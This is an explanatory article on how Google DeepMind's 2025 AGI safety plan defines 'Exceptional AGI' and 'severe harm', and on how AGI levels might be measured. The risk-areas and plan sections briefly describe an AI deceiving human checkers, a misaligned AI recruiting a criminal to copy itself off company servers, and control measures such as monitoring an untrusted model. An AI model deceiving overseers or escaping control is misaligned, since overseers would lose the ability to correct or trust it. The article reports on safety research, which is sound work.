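# "Exceptional AGI" and "severe harm": how Google DeepMind's 2025 safety approach defines its scope

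## What did Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper define?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), is a research plan from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. It covers the risk that a very capable AI system does damage on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole, and the technical work that might prevent this. Two definitions limit its scope. "Exceptional AGI" is a level of ability that an AI system might reach, and "severe harm" is a class of outcome that the plan is meant to avoid.

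Google DeepMind released the paper on 2 April 2025. Rohin Shah heads the list of thirty authors, which also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist. The paper runs to 145 pages, as Nolan reported in the *Fortune* article *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*. Shah and colleagues describe the 2025 approach as a "research agenda" and "a roadmap rather than a solution". They call it exploratory and expect to revise it as evidence comes in. They regard it as half of what is needed. The other half is governance, such as laws and shared industry standards, which they consider at least as important. If one developer protects its models well and another does not, an attacker can switch to the second.

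### The two definitions

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. The term has had several meanings. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Legg, unaware of that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and adds that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. A safety plan for AGI therefore has to specify which kind it covers.

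Shah and colleagues took their definition of exceptional AGI from Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind scheme that grades AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Exceptional AGI is Level 4 of that scheme, a system that performs at or above "the 99th percentile of skilled adults" across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

This definition describes the system that Shah and colleagues are planning for. They explain that no single level of general ability could mark the point where danger begins, because different harms depend on different abilities. They chose one level "for illustrative purposes", to have something concrete to reason about. They also assumed that such a system would come from foundation models, so the plan concentrates on these. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind today's chatbots, that learn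 from broad collections of data and can serve many purposes.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". This definition narrows the paper's scope from everything that can go wrong with AI to the outcomes worth planning against. According to the paper, companies can handle most risks by releasing a technology in stages and fixing faults as they appear, but this method is unacceptable for severe harm because the first case would do too much damage to wait for and learn from. The paper does not set an exact threshold for severe harm.

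The paper defines Exceptional AGI by a system's ability, which a laboratory can try to measure before anyone outside has used the system. Severe harm describes an event, and its severity also depends on who uses the system, what they want from it and how well the rest of the world can defend itself. An Exceptional AGI used only to prepare tax returns would therefore meet the first definition without ever causing an incident that meets the second.

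### Four areas of risk

The 2025 approach also sorts the routes to harm into four areas by the kind of countermeasure each one needs. The right countermeasure depends heavily on whether anyone intends harm and, if so, who.

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker enlists it to attack critical infrastructure.
- *Misalignment*: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong and that human checkers accept.
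- *Mistakes*: the AI causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI "knows", a word they use very broadly. It covers cases where a model acts, as if by instinct, on a bias it picked up in training, and cases where a model has come to believe a harmful action is good. The areas can also overlap. If a misaligned AI recruited a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, that would be both misalignment and misuse.

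The plan addresses only misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind leaves out mistakes because it thinks they are much less likely to cause severe harm, and structural risks because a single developer can do little about them.

The plan does not cover a chatbot that gives someone bad medical advice. The advice could seriously harm or even kill that person, but this would not be significant harm to humanity, and people are already regularly harmed by poor advice from other sources. If the chatbot did not know the advice was wrong, the case is also a mistake, which the plan excludes separately. If it did know, the case would be misalignment, but the harm would still be far too small to fall within the plan.

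Suppose a chatbot helps someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. This is misuse, because the user intends harm and the developer does not. The plan covers it, since large numbers of deaths are the sort of outcome that meets the definition of severe harm. Under the definition of Exceptional AGI, planners have to prepare for a chatbot that works like a leading specialist across many of the fields the project needs and can find the errors in the user's own attempts.

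### What the plan proposes

The first step in preventing misuse is to find out whether a model could cause severe harm. Researchers write tasks that stand in for dangerous activities and measure how well the model does on them. A low score supports the argument that the model needs no special protection. If the model scores high, Google DeepMind would train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for users who try to get around the refusals, and perhaps limit the riskiest abilities to vetted customers. It would also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards. A team of testers would then attack all of these protections to find out how well they work.

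Google carries out this part of the plan through the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for testing its most powerful foundation models against capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of a specific ability at which a model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm. When a model reaches a threshold, Google assesses the risk and adds protections until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

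Google published the first version of the Framework in May 2024, before the 2025 approach, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026 and was still the newest five months later, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applies the Framework to a current model and covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

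Of the two definitions, only severe harm has a counterpart in the thresholds of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In version 3.1 (2026), the main thresholds all refer to severe harm or to particular abilities that could lead to it. One of them, for example, concerns a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm "at severe scale". No threshold is a level of general ability like Exceptional AGI, so a model can trigger the Framework's protections while falling well short of the 99th percentile at most tasks. Google uses severe harm more in practice, while Exceptional AGI mainly guides its longer-term research.

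Much of that research concerns misalignment, against which the 2025 approach has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to pursue the goals its developers intend. This becomes difficult once the model's work is too advanced for people to judge, so Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help, for example by having two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The second, in case that training fails, is to treat the model like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

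Both halves of the plan should end in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The simplest version argues that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Google DeepMind thought this argument suited the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying.

### A lower bar in the public announcement

Most people who heard about the paper in April 2025 will have met a different definition of AGI. In the blog post that announced it, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Dragan, Shah and colleagues described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and wrote that it could arrive within the coming years. Google (2025) repeated the description in a short notice the next day. Neither text mentions the 99th percentile. (The blog post also has "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes", though that difference is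 only one of wording.)

The announcement sets a clearly lower bar for AGI than the paper sets for Exceptional AGI. A system that drafted contracts as well as an ordinary lawyer, and did comparably well at most other mental work, would count as AGI under the announcement. It would not count as Exceptional AGI, which has to match the top one per cent of people with the relevant skill. Breadth is harder to compare, since "most cognitive tasks" could well include more than "a wide range of non-physical tasks", but the required skill levels are far apart. In the levels scheme, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, Level 2 begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and Level 3 at the 90th, so a system at the median is two levels below Level 4.

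Shah and colleagues wrote that they were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that "powerful AI systems" would exist by 2030. The headline of Nolan's article turned this into a prediction that AGI would match human skills by that year. That prediction is firmer than anything they wrote and describes a weaker system than the one they were planning for.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the plan could apply to more than one definition of AGI and that a strict definition was "not central to our argument". This is largely right for misuse, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon works the same way whatever the model is called. It is less convincing for misalignment. A good specialist can check the work of a system that performs like an average professional, but if a system outperforms nearly every specialist, there may be no one available who can check its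 work unaided. Research on AI-assisted judging exists largely for that situation. Nolan also reported a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, who said the concept of AGI is too loosely defined to evaluate rigorously. Naming a percentile partly answers her objection, but only if someone can measure it.

Google DeepMind has continued to use the lower threshold for AGI elsewhere. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean a system that does at least as well as the median person across a very broad set of cognitive tasks. Legg, Allan Dafoe and Samuel Albanie worked on both that report and the 2025 approach. When the company's researchers write "AGI" without specifying a level, they may mean a system far less capable than the one this safety plan was written for.

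## What does the 99th percentile of skilled adults mean?

Exceptional AGI is one cell in the grid that *Levels of AGI* uses to classify AI systems. The rows are six levels of performance, numbered 0 to 5, and the columns are two categories of generality, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. That range must include metacognitive tasks, which concern a system's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

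| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson | None in 2023 |
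| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None in 2023 (would be artificial superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues consider these placements approximate. Their two examples at Level 4 are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Each plays one game extremely well and can do nothing else. They listed no general AI system at Level 4 in 2023, and still listed none when they revised the paper in September 2025.

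Level 1 compares a system with people who lack the skill, while Levels 2 to 4 compare it with people who have it. So a program that drafts contracts better than any untrained person but worse than the median lawyer is still at Level 1 for that task.

### Six principles

Morris and colleagues arrived at this scheme by comparing nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas, from Alan Turing's imitation game to the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They drew six principles from the comparison:

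1. Judge a system by what it can do, whatever the mechanism. It does not have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. Count both generality and performance. A chatbot that will discuss any subject but is often wrong has only the first.
3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, and do not require physical ones.
4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score than standard AI tests.
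6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

The third and fourth principles affect the definition of Exceptional AGI most. Under the fourth, a system can reach Level 4 without being deployed. Morris and colleagues chose this rule because deployment also depends on factors other than ability, such as law, public acceptance and safety. If a system had to replace a certain share of workers to count as AGI, a capable system might fail to qualify only because regulators had kept it off the market.

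A system's best performance may differ from the performance most users get. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, at Level 3. They think it may perform only at Level 2 in practice, because most people find it hard to write prompts that bring out its best work. They would like tests to approximate the results users actually get. But a system's best performance matters more for a plan against misuse, because a determined attacker can learn to write good prompts.

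The scheme rates autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from work people do without AI, through AI as a tool or collaborator, to a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues expect Exceptional AGI to make full autonomy feasible, but whoever deploys the system can still choose to give it less. A system that only answers questions can therefore be an Exceptional AGI.

### "Skilled adults"

Each percentile is relative to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues, for example, would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes with the task, so an Exceptional AGI would have to match the top 1% of chemists at chemistry and the top 1% of tax lawyers at tax law.

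For specialised work, the 99th percentile of skilled adults is a much higher bar than the 99th percentile of all adults. Suppose one adult in a thousand has a certain skill, and everyone who has it does better than everyone who lacks it. The top 1% of the skilled group are then one in 100,000 adults, which puts them at or above the 99.999th percentile of all adults.

GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it reported a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) could find no official source for that percentile. The closest match was a chart for a February sitting in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. On a chart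 for a July sitting, the same score was at about the 68th percentile.

Martínez then modelled the scores of first-time candidates as a bell curve, which put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile. Among only the candidates who passed, it fell to about the 48th percentile overall (the 45th in a table in the same paper) and about the 15th on the essay half of the exam. The drop from 62 to 48 is the expected result of excluding those who failed. If 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 27 of the 100 fail, then 35 of the 73 who pass score below it, or 48%.

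On this exam, the same answers would put GPT-4 at about Level 3 compared with the February candidates, at Level 2 compared with first-time candidates, and just short of Level 2 compared with people who had qualified as lawyers. The qualified lawyers come closest to "skilled adults", but the comparison is still imperfect because Martínez doubts that the exam, especially its multiple-choice half, reflects what lawyers do at work.

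Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule of comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill. They place DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because it produces better images than most people can draw. Most people have never learned to draw, so this is little evidence of how the program would rank among trained illustrators.

The rule also does not specify who counts as skilled. In chess, the group could be everyone who knows the rules or only people who play in tournaments, and a player near the top of the first group might be unremarkable in the second. Percentiles from different schemes are also not interchangeable. Burnell and colleagues propose a comparison with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whatever their particular skills.

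### "At least the 99th percentile"

A percentile is a rank. If 2 million people have a skill, 20,000 of them outperform a system exactly at the threshold, and if only 500 have it, 5 do. Some skills, such as reading a little-known ancient script, have fewer than a hundred practitioners. One per cent of such a group is less than one person, so in effect the system has to match the group's best member.

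The words "at least" make the 99th percentile a minimum. Level 4 covers everything from there up to Level 5, where a system outperforms every human. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, but Morris and colleagues still put it at Level 4, one level below the modern chess program Stockfish. Two Level 4 systems could therefore differ in skill as much as a strong professional and a world champion.

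A percentile rank also doesn't show how much people differ in skill. When nearly all trained people do a task about equally well, as with routine bookkeeping, someone at the 99th percentile may be hardly better than someone at the 90th. In research mathematics, the best few people can sometimes solve problems that no one else in the field can.

The percentile does not account for speed or quantity, so a thousand copies of a system have the same percentile as one copy, although together they can do far more work. Shah and colleagues note that merely automating what people can already do, and running it at much larger scale and speed, could lead to results beyond what humans accomplish. An Exceptional AGI could therefore have effects that a specialist at the 99th percentile could not, even if it were no better than that specialist at any single task.

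### "A wide range of" tasks

Morris and colleagues use the phrase "wide range" in their table and "most tasks" in their introduction, but set no number for either. They expect that a general system would have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks in some future test, though probably not all. They point out that people are also inconsistent across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI against five criteria, gives the scheme a high mark for fixing generality as a requirement in advance. It gives only a partial mark for the percentiles, because how they translate into levels remains open.

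A scale with only two grades of generality also hides large differences. A system at the 99th percentile in the mental work of fifty occupations could count as general, and so could one at that level in five hundred. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this two-grade scale with a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, which grades generality by the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

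Breadth separates an Exceptional AGI from a system with a few spectacular results. Morris and colleagues expected general systems to perform some tasks above their overall level. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI achievements, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Very few specialists could match either. A system that can do such things is at or above Level 4 for that kind of work, but to be an Exceptional AGI it would also have to do about as well at a wide range of other mental work, such as editing novels or negotiating contracts.

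The range of tasks also includes metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills. Morris and colleagues consider this ability essential because developers can't prepare a system in advance for everything people might use it for. Shah and colleagues leave out metacognitive tasks when they restate the definition. Elsewhere, they postpone work on one kind of risk, partly because the AI systems of early 2025 were still weak at this sort of learning, but a system that met the full definition of Level 4 would not be.

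### How many people have such breadth?

An Exceptional AGI would be compared with a different group of specialists in each field, and hardly anyone is in the top 1% of many fields at once. If skills were independent, so that being good at one made a person no more likely to be good at another, one person in 10,000 would be in the top 1% of two given skills, and one in a million in the top 1% of three. For ten skills, it would be one person in a hundred billion billion (10²⁰), and only about eight billion people are alive.

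Real abilities are correlated, which makes such combinations more common. In *The number of exceptional people* (2025), Gignac simulated 20 million people with three traits: intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. He counted those at least two standard deviations above average on all three (roughly the top 2.3% on each). If the traits were independent, there would be about 12 such people in a million. With correlations taken from earlier research, there were about 85 in a million, seven times as many. Two of the three traits are aspects of personality, so his figures illustrate the effect of correlation but don't measure how rare any set of skills is.

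Mental abilities are more consistently related to one another. *Intellectual giftedness in adult lifespan* (Toffalini, Borella and colleagues, 2025) analysed the intelligence test results of 2,173 Italians. The average correlation between the parts of the test was just above 0.30 at ages 16 to 24 and about 0.55 at ages 85 to 90.

These correlations allow a rough estimate. If ten skills each follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.30, about 7 people in 100 million would be in the top 1% of all ten, or a few hundred of the world's adults. With a correlation of 0.50, it would be about 9 people in a million. Both figures are far higher than the 10⁻²⁰ calculated for independent skills, which greatly exaggerates how rare such people are.

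Professional skills are probably harder to combine than this estimate suggests. Anyone can attempt an intelligence test without training, but it takes years to become a good epidemiologist or patent lawyer, and time spent training for one can't be spent on the other. A wide range of tasks would also involve many more than ten skills. Few people, and quite possibly none, would have the breadth of an Exceptional AGI, even though thousands of specialists might outperform it in their own fields.

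### "Non-physical"

The definition leaves out tasks that need a body, so a system could be an Exceptional AGI even if it couldn't fold a towel. The definition covers only part of many jobs. In surgery, for instance, it would include reading the scans and planning the operation but not making the incision.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether AGI should need a robot body. Most of the definitions they examined concern mental tasks only. One exception is from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose five proposed tests for AGI include working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Morris and colleagues also observe that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities. If they had also required physical skills, a system that could do almost any office job at the highest standard might not have qualified as AGI.

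"Levels of AGI" says that physical skills make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for AGI. It allows that a system might need experience of the physical world to learn certain mental tasks. In that case, the system might need a body to reach AGI, but the test for AGI would still consist of mental tasks.

Later work has mostly treated cognitive and physical abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for this in ten cognitive areas, such as reasoning and memory. Genewein and colleagues leave predictions about robotics out of their report on what might follow AGI. Robotics researchers have begun to use a separate name for their goal, "Physical AGI". *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a system that can act effectively across different tasks, surroundings and robot bodies,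 and can learn new skills without being redesigned for each task. The paper treats this as a future goal, and an Exceptional AGI could exist well before anyone reached it.

The definition excludes physical tasks, but Shah and colleagues say that embodied agents, meaning AI systems with a robot or other machine as a body, could add further risk. For example, a misaligned system might develop weapons and use them as threats. The researchers expect their general approach to work for such agents too, although the details would differ.

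"Non-physical" limits the tasks that count towards the definition, but not the harm a system could do. A system without a body can still have physical effects by giving instructions to people or operating equipment through software, as the AI agent does in Shah and colleagues' example of an overloaded power line.

### From "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional"

In 2023 Morris and colleagues called Level 4 "Virtuoso". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues presented the scheme at the International Conference on Machine Learning (*Position*, 2024). In the 2025 approach, Shah and colleagues changed the name to "Exceptional AGI", explaining only, in a footnote, that the term "better captures this capability level". A virtuoso is usually a master of one art, so the old word may have suited a chess computer better than a system with many abilities.

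Morris and colleagues replaced "Virtuoso" with "Exceptional" in their September 2025 revision. They kept the 99th percentile threshold and the two examples, Deep Blue and AlphaGo, so "Virtuoso AGI" in an older text means the same thing as "Exceptional AGI". The new name has since spread beyond Google DeepMind's papers, including to *Defining AI Agents*, which uses it in its version of the table.

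### Where other definitions of AGI fall

Morris and colleagues also used their levels to classify other people's definitions of AGI. They matched Level 4 to OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The match is loose because the charter includes autonomy, which Morris and colleagues grade separately, and counts only work with economic value. Much of that work is physical, but they doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company had closed its robotics research division in 2021.

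They considered Level 2, "Competent", the best match for many other definitions, and named three:

- Shane Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.
- Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, described it as AI that is not specialised but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human.
- Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial capable intelligence". His test was whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

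At the low end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because generality was what mattered. Morris and colleagues put that definition at Level 1.

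## How could anyone tell that a system had reached this level?

*Levels of AGI* defines Exceptional AGI by a percentile but contains no test for it. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make up the "wide range", what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as the metacognitive ones, are compulsory. They chose not to propose a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) because they thought the job was too complex for one paper and wanted people from many disciplines and organisations to have a say in it.

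Morris and colleagues would like a benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. Some tasks would be open-ended enough to need human judges. To prove that a system has not reached a level, testers would only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Proving that it has reached one is harder. Morris and colleagues would accept a system that passed the majority of the tasks, including new ones, since any failures testers hadn't found would probably be too unusual to matter in practice. But they also expect to require a very high share, which is stricter than a majority, and they leave the exact figure to future research.

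The share of tasks on which a system must reach a level could decide how an uneven system is rated. Suppose a system takes 100 tasks and performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 85 of them and at the 40th percentile on the other 15. If the required share is 80%, the system is an Exceptional AGI. If it is 90%, the system is only at Level 1, because it reaches even the 50th percentile on just 85 tasks. If testers average the percentiles instead, they get about 90, which is Level 3.

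*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes the same gap in definitions of AGI based on outperforming people. These definitions don't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results or what score counts as success. Whoever claims to have built AGI has to decide these things, and can choose tasks that suit the system.

Testers would also have to decide whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI. Morris and colleagues think this depends on the task. For example, it makes sense to compare a self-driving car's safety with that of people driving cars with modern safety features, since that is how people would otherwise drive. For Exceptional AGI, allowing AI tools could make the threshold almost unreachable. If tax lawyers in the comparison group could use the best AI system available, the top 1% of them would probably do better than that system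 on its own, because they could start from its answer and correct it.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Morris and Legg, proposed a way to measure progress towards AGI. They test the mental abilities that people draw on in many kinds of work, instead of testing the work itself. Using research from psychology and neuroscience, they divide these abilities into ten "cognitive faculties":

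- *Perception*: taking in information from images, sound and text.
- *Generation*: producing text, speech, movements or computer commands.
- *Attention*: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- *Learning*: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- *Memory*: storing information and retrieving it later.
- *Reasoning*: drawing valid conclusions.
- *Metacognition*: knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
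- *Executive functions*: planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.
- *Problem solving*: finding solutions to problems in a particular field.
- *Social cognition*: interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

The last two combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

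Their procedure has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty.
2. Have a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The ten results together form its cognitive profile.

Testers should keep the tasks private, or "held out". If the questions and answers were in a system's training data, a high score may reflect only memorization. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to check both the tasks and the results. The tasks for each faculty should vary in difficulty and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI. They should also come in several formats, because a quirk of one format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

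Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on every faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the test covers. Even then, the researchers would want further investigation before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people covers the full range of human ability.

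All three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests they found for other faculties were public, and they are working with academics to develop private ones. The shortage of good tests for learning and metacognition is a particular problem for the levels scheme, which requires both.

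It is also uncertain how well a profile would predict performance at work. A system with excellent scores for memory and reasoning might still give mediocre tax advice. Burnell and colleagues expect each faculty to matter for some practical tasks but say researchers still have to demonstrate this. They recommend testing a system separately on the work its users will give it.

### Ordinary adults and skilled adults

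The top profile and Exceptional AGI both use the 99th percentile, but they apply it to different people and different tasks.

| | Exceptional AGI | Top cognitive profile |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Adults who have the skill in question | A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
| What testers measure | Realistic non-physical tasks | Ten mental faculties |
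| Breadth required | Most tasks, with no exact share | All ten faculties |

The top profile is a much lower standard for specialised skills. Suppose 2% of the adults in a representative sample can program, and all of them score higher on a programming test than everyone else. The top 1% of the sample is then the better half of the programmers. A system at the 99th percentile of all adults therefore only matches the median programmer, which is Level 2 in the levels scheme.

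The difference is even larger for rarer skills. If only one adult in 200 could program, someone who could not program at all could be at the 99th percentile of all adults. Programming is a realistic example, because Burnell and colleagues include writing and understanding code in their list of abilities, along with legal, medical and financial knowledge. For abilities that practically every adult uses, such as paying attention, the two comparison groups are nearly the same, so the thresholds are too.

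The top profile is stricter about breadth than the levels scheme, but neither reaching that profile nor qualifying as an Exceptional AGI would guarantee the other. For example, a system could perform at the 99th percentile of specialists on most professional tasks and still be easily distracted by irrelevant information. It might qualify as an Exceptional AGI, since the levels scheme allows some failures, but its low attention score would keep it from the top profile.

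### How many people would have to take the test?

Percentiles near the top of a distribution are hard to estimate because few people score that high. Suppose testers recruit 100 people at random from the relevant group. Each person has a 99% chance of being below the true 99th percentile, so the chance that all 100 are below it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a system could outperform everyone in the sample and still be below the threshold. A system at the true 98th percentile would outperform all 100 people about 13% of the time.

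A sample of 1,000 people should contain about ten above the true 99th-percentile threshold, but the actual number varies by chance. The standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. The score that testers take to be the 99th percentile could therefore lie anywhere between roughly the 98.4th and 99.6th percentiles. About one person in 62 scores above the bottom of that range and one in 250 above the top, a fourfold difference. With 10,000 people, the range narrows to about 98.8 to 99.2.

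Testing for Exceptional AGI requires a new sample of specialists for every skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues could use one large sample for all ten faculties. Testing fifty kinds of specialist work with 1,000 people each would take 50,000 specialists, or about 200 years of full-time work if each person worked for one day. Many fields also don't have 1,000 specialists to recruit.

Requiring a high score on every faculty could also cause testers to miss a system exactly at the threshold. Such a system has about an even chance of scoring above the threshold on any one faculty but, if the measurement errors were independent, only about one chance in a thousand of doing so on all ten. AI systems can also give very different answers when testers repeat the same task. Burnell and colleagues therefore want every score to include an estimate of its uncertainty. They considered requiring a system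 to match the best person in the sample but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate.

### A score out of 100

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a different measure in *A Definition of AGI*. They also test ten abilities, but they award points for tasks that a well-educated adult can do and don't calculate percentiles. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by analysing the results of many kinds of cognitive test. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

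| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

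The total more than doubled in two years, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, such as the gist of a story or a user's preferences. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such a gap. A system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term storage, and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how developers work around such weaknesses. A model that can't store memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the internet. They call these techniques "capability contortions" and think the workarounds make a system look more general than it is. Morris and colleagues would probably accept a workaround that produces good results on realistic tasks, since they don't consider how a system gets its results.

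The test is a list of tasks with examples, and anyone can grade a system against it by hand. This format makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, though two graders may reach different totals. The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the leading models of late 2026 have no comparable figure.

Even a score of 100% would not show that a system was an Exceptional AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that well-educated people often have and deliberately left out specialised professional knowledge. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, but the test only runs from arithmetic to calculus, far below what a research mathematician can do.

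### Uneven systems

AI researchers call a system "jagged" when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that most people find easy. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the system's score and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the human scores, a measure of how much those scores vary. The result is how many standard deviations the system scores above or below the average person.

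Two tests illustrate the method. The 2025 AIME is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions. People averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 standard deviations above the human average on the contest and 0.47 above it on the puzzles.

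If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 3 Pro scored at about the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 68th in visual puzzles. Morris, Altman and colleagues say that the floor of a system's general ability determines its level of AGI, so a very high score in mathematics can't make up for a weakness elsewhere. On these two tests alone, Gemini 3 Pro would be at Level 2. They say the comparison only illustrates the method. The two tests also had different comparison groups, and the mathematics contestants were secondary school students, whom few people would consider expert mathematicians.

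The contest is also too easy to measure the top of the range. On the same bell curve, the 99th percentile is about 14.4 out of 15, so a system that only just reached it would score almost the same as one far better than any contestant.

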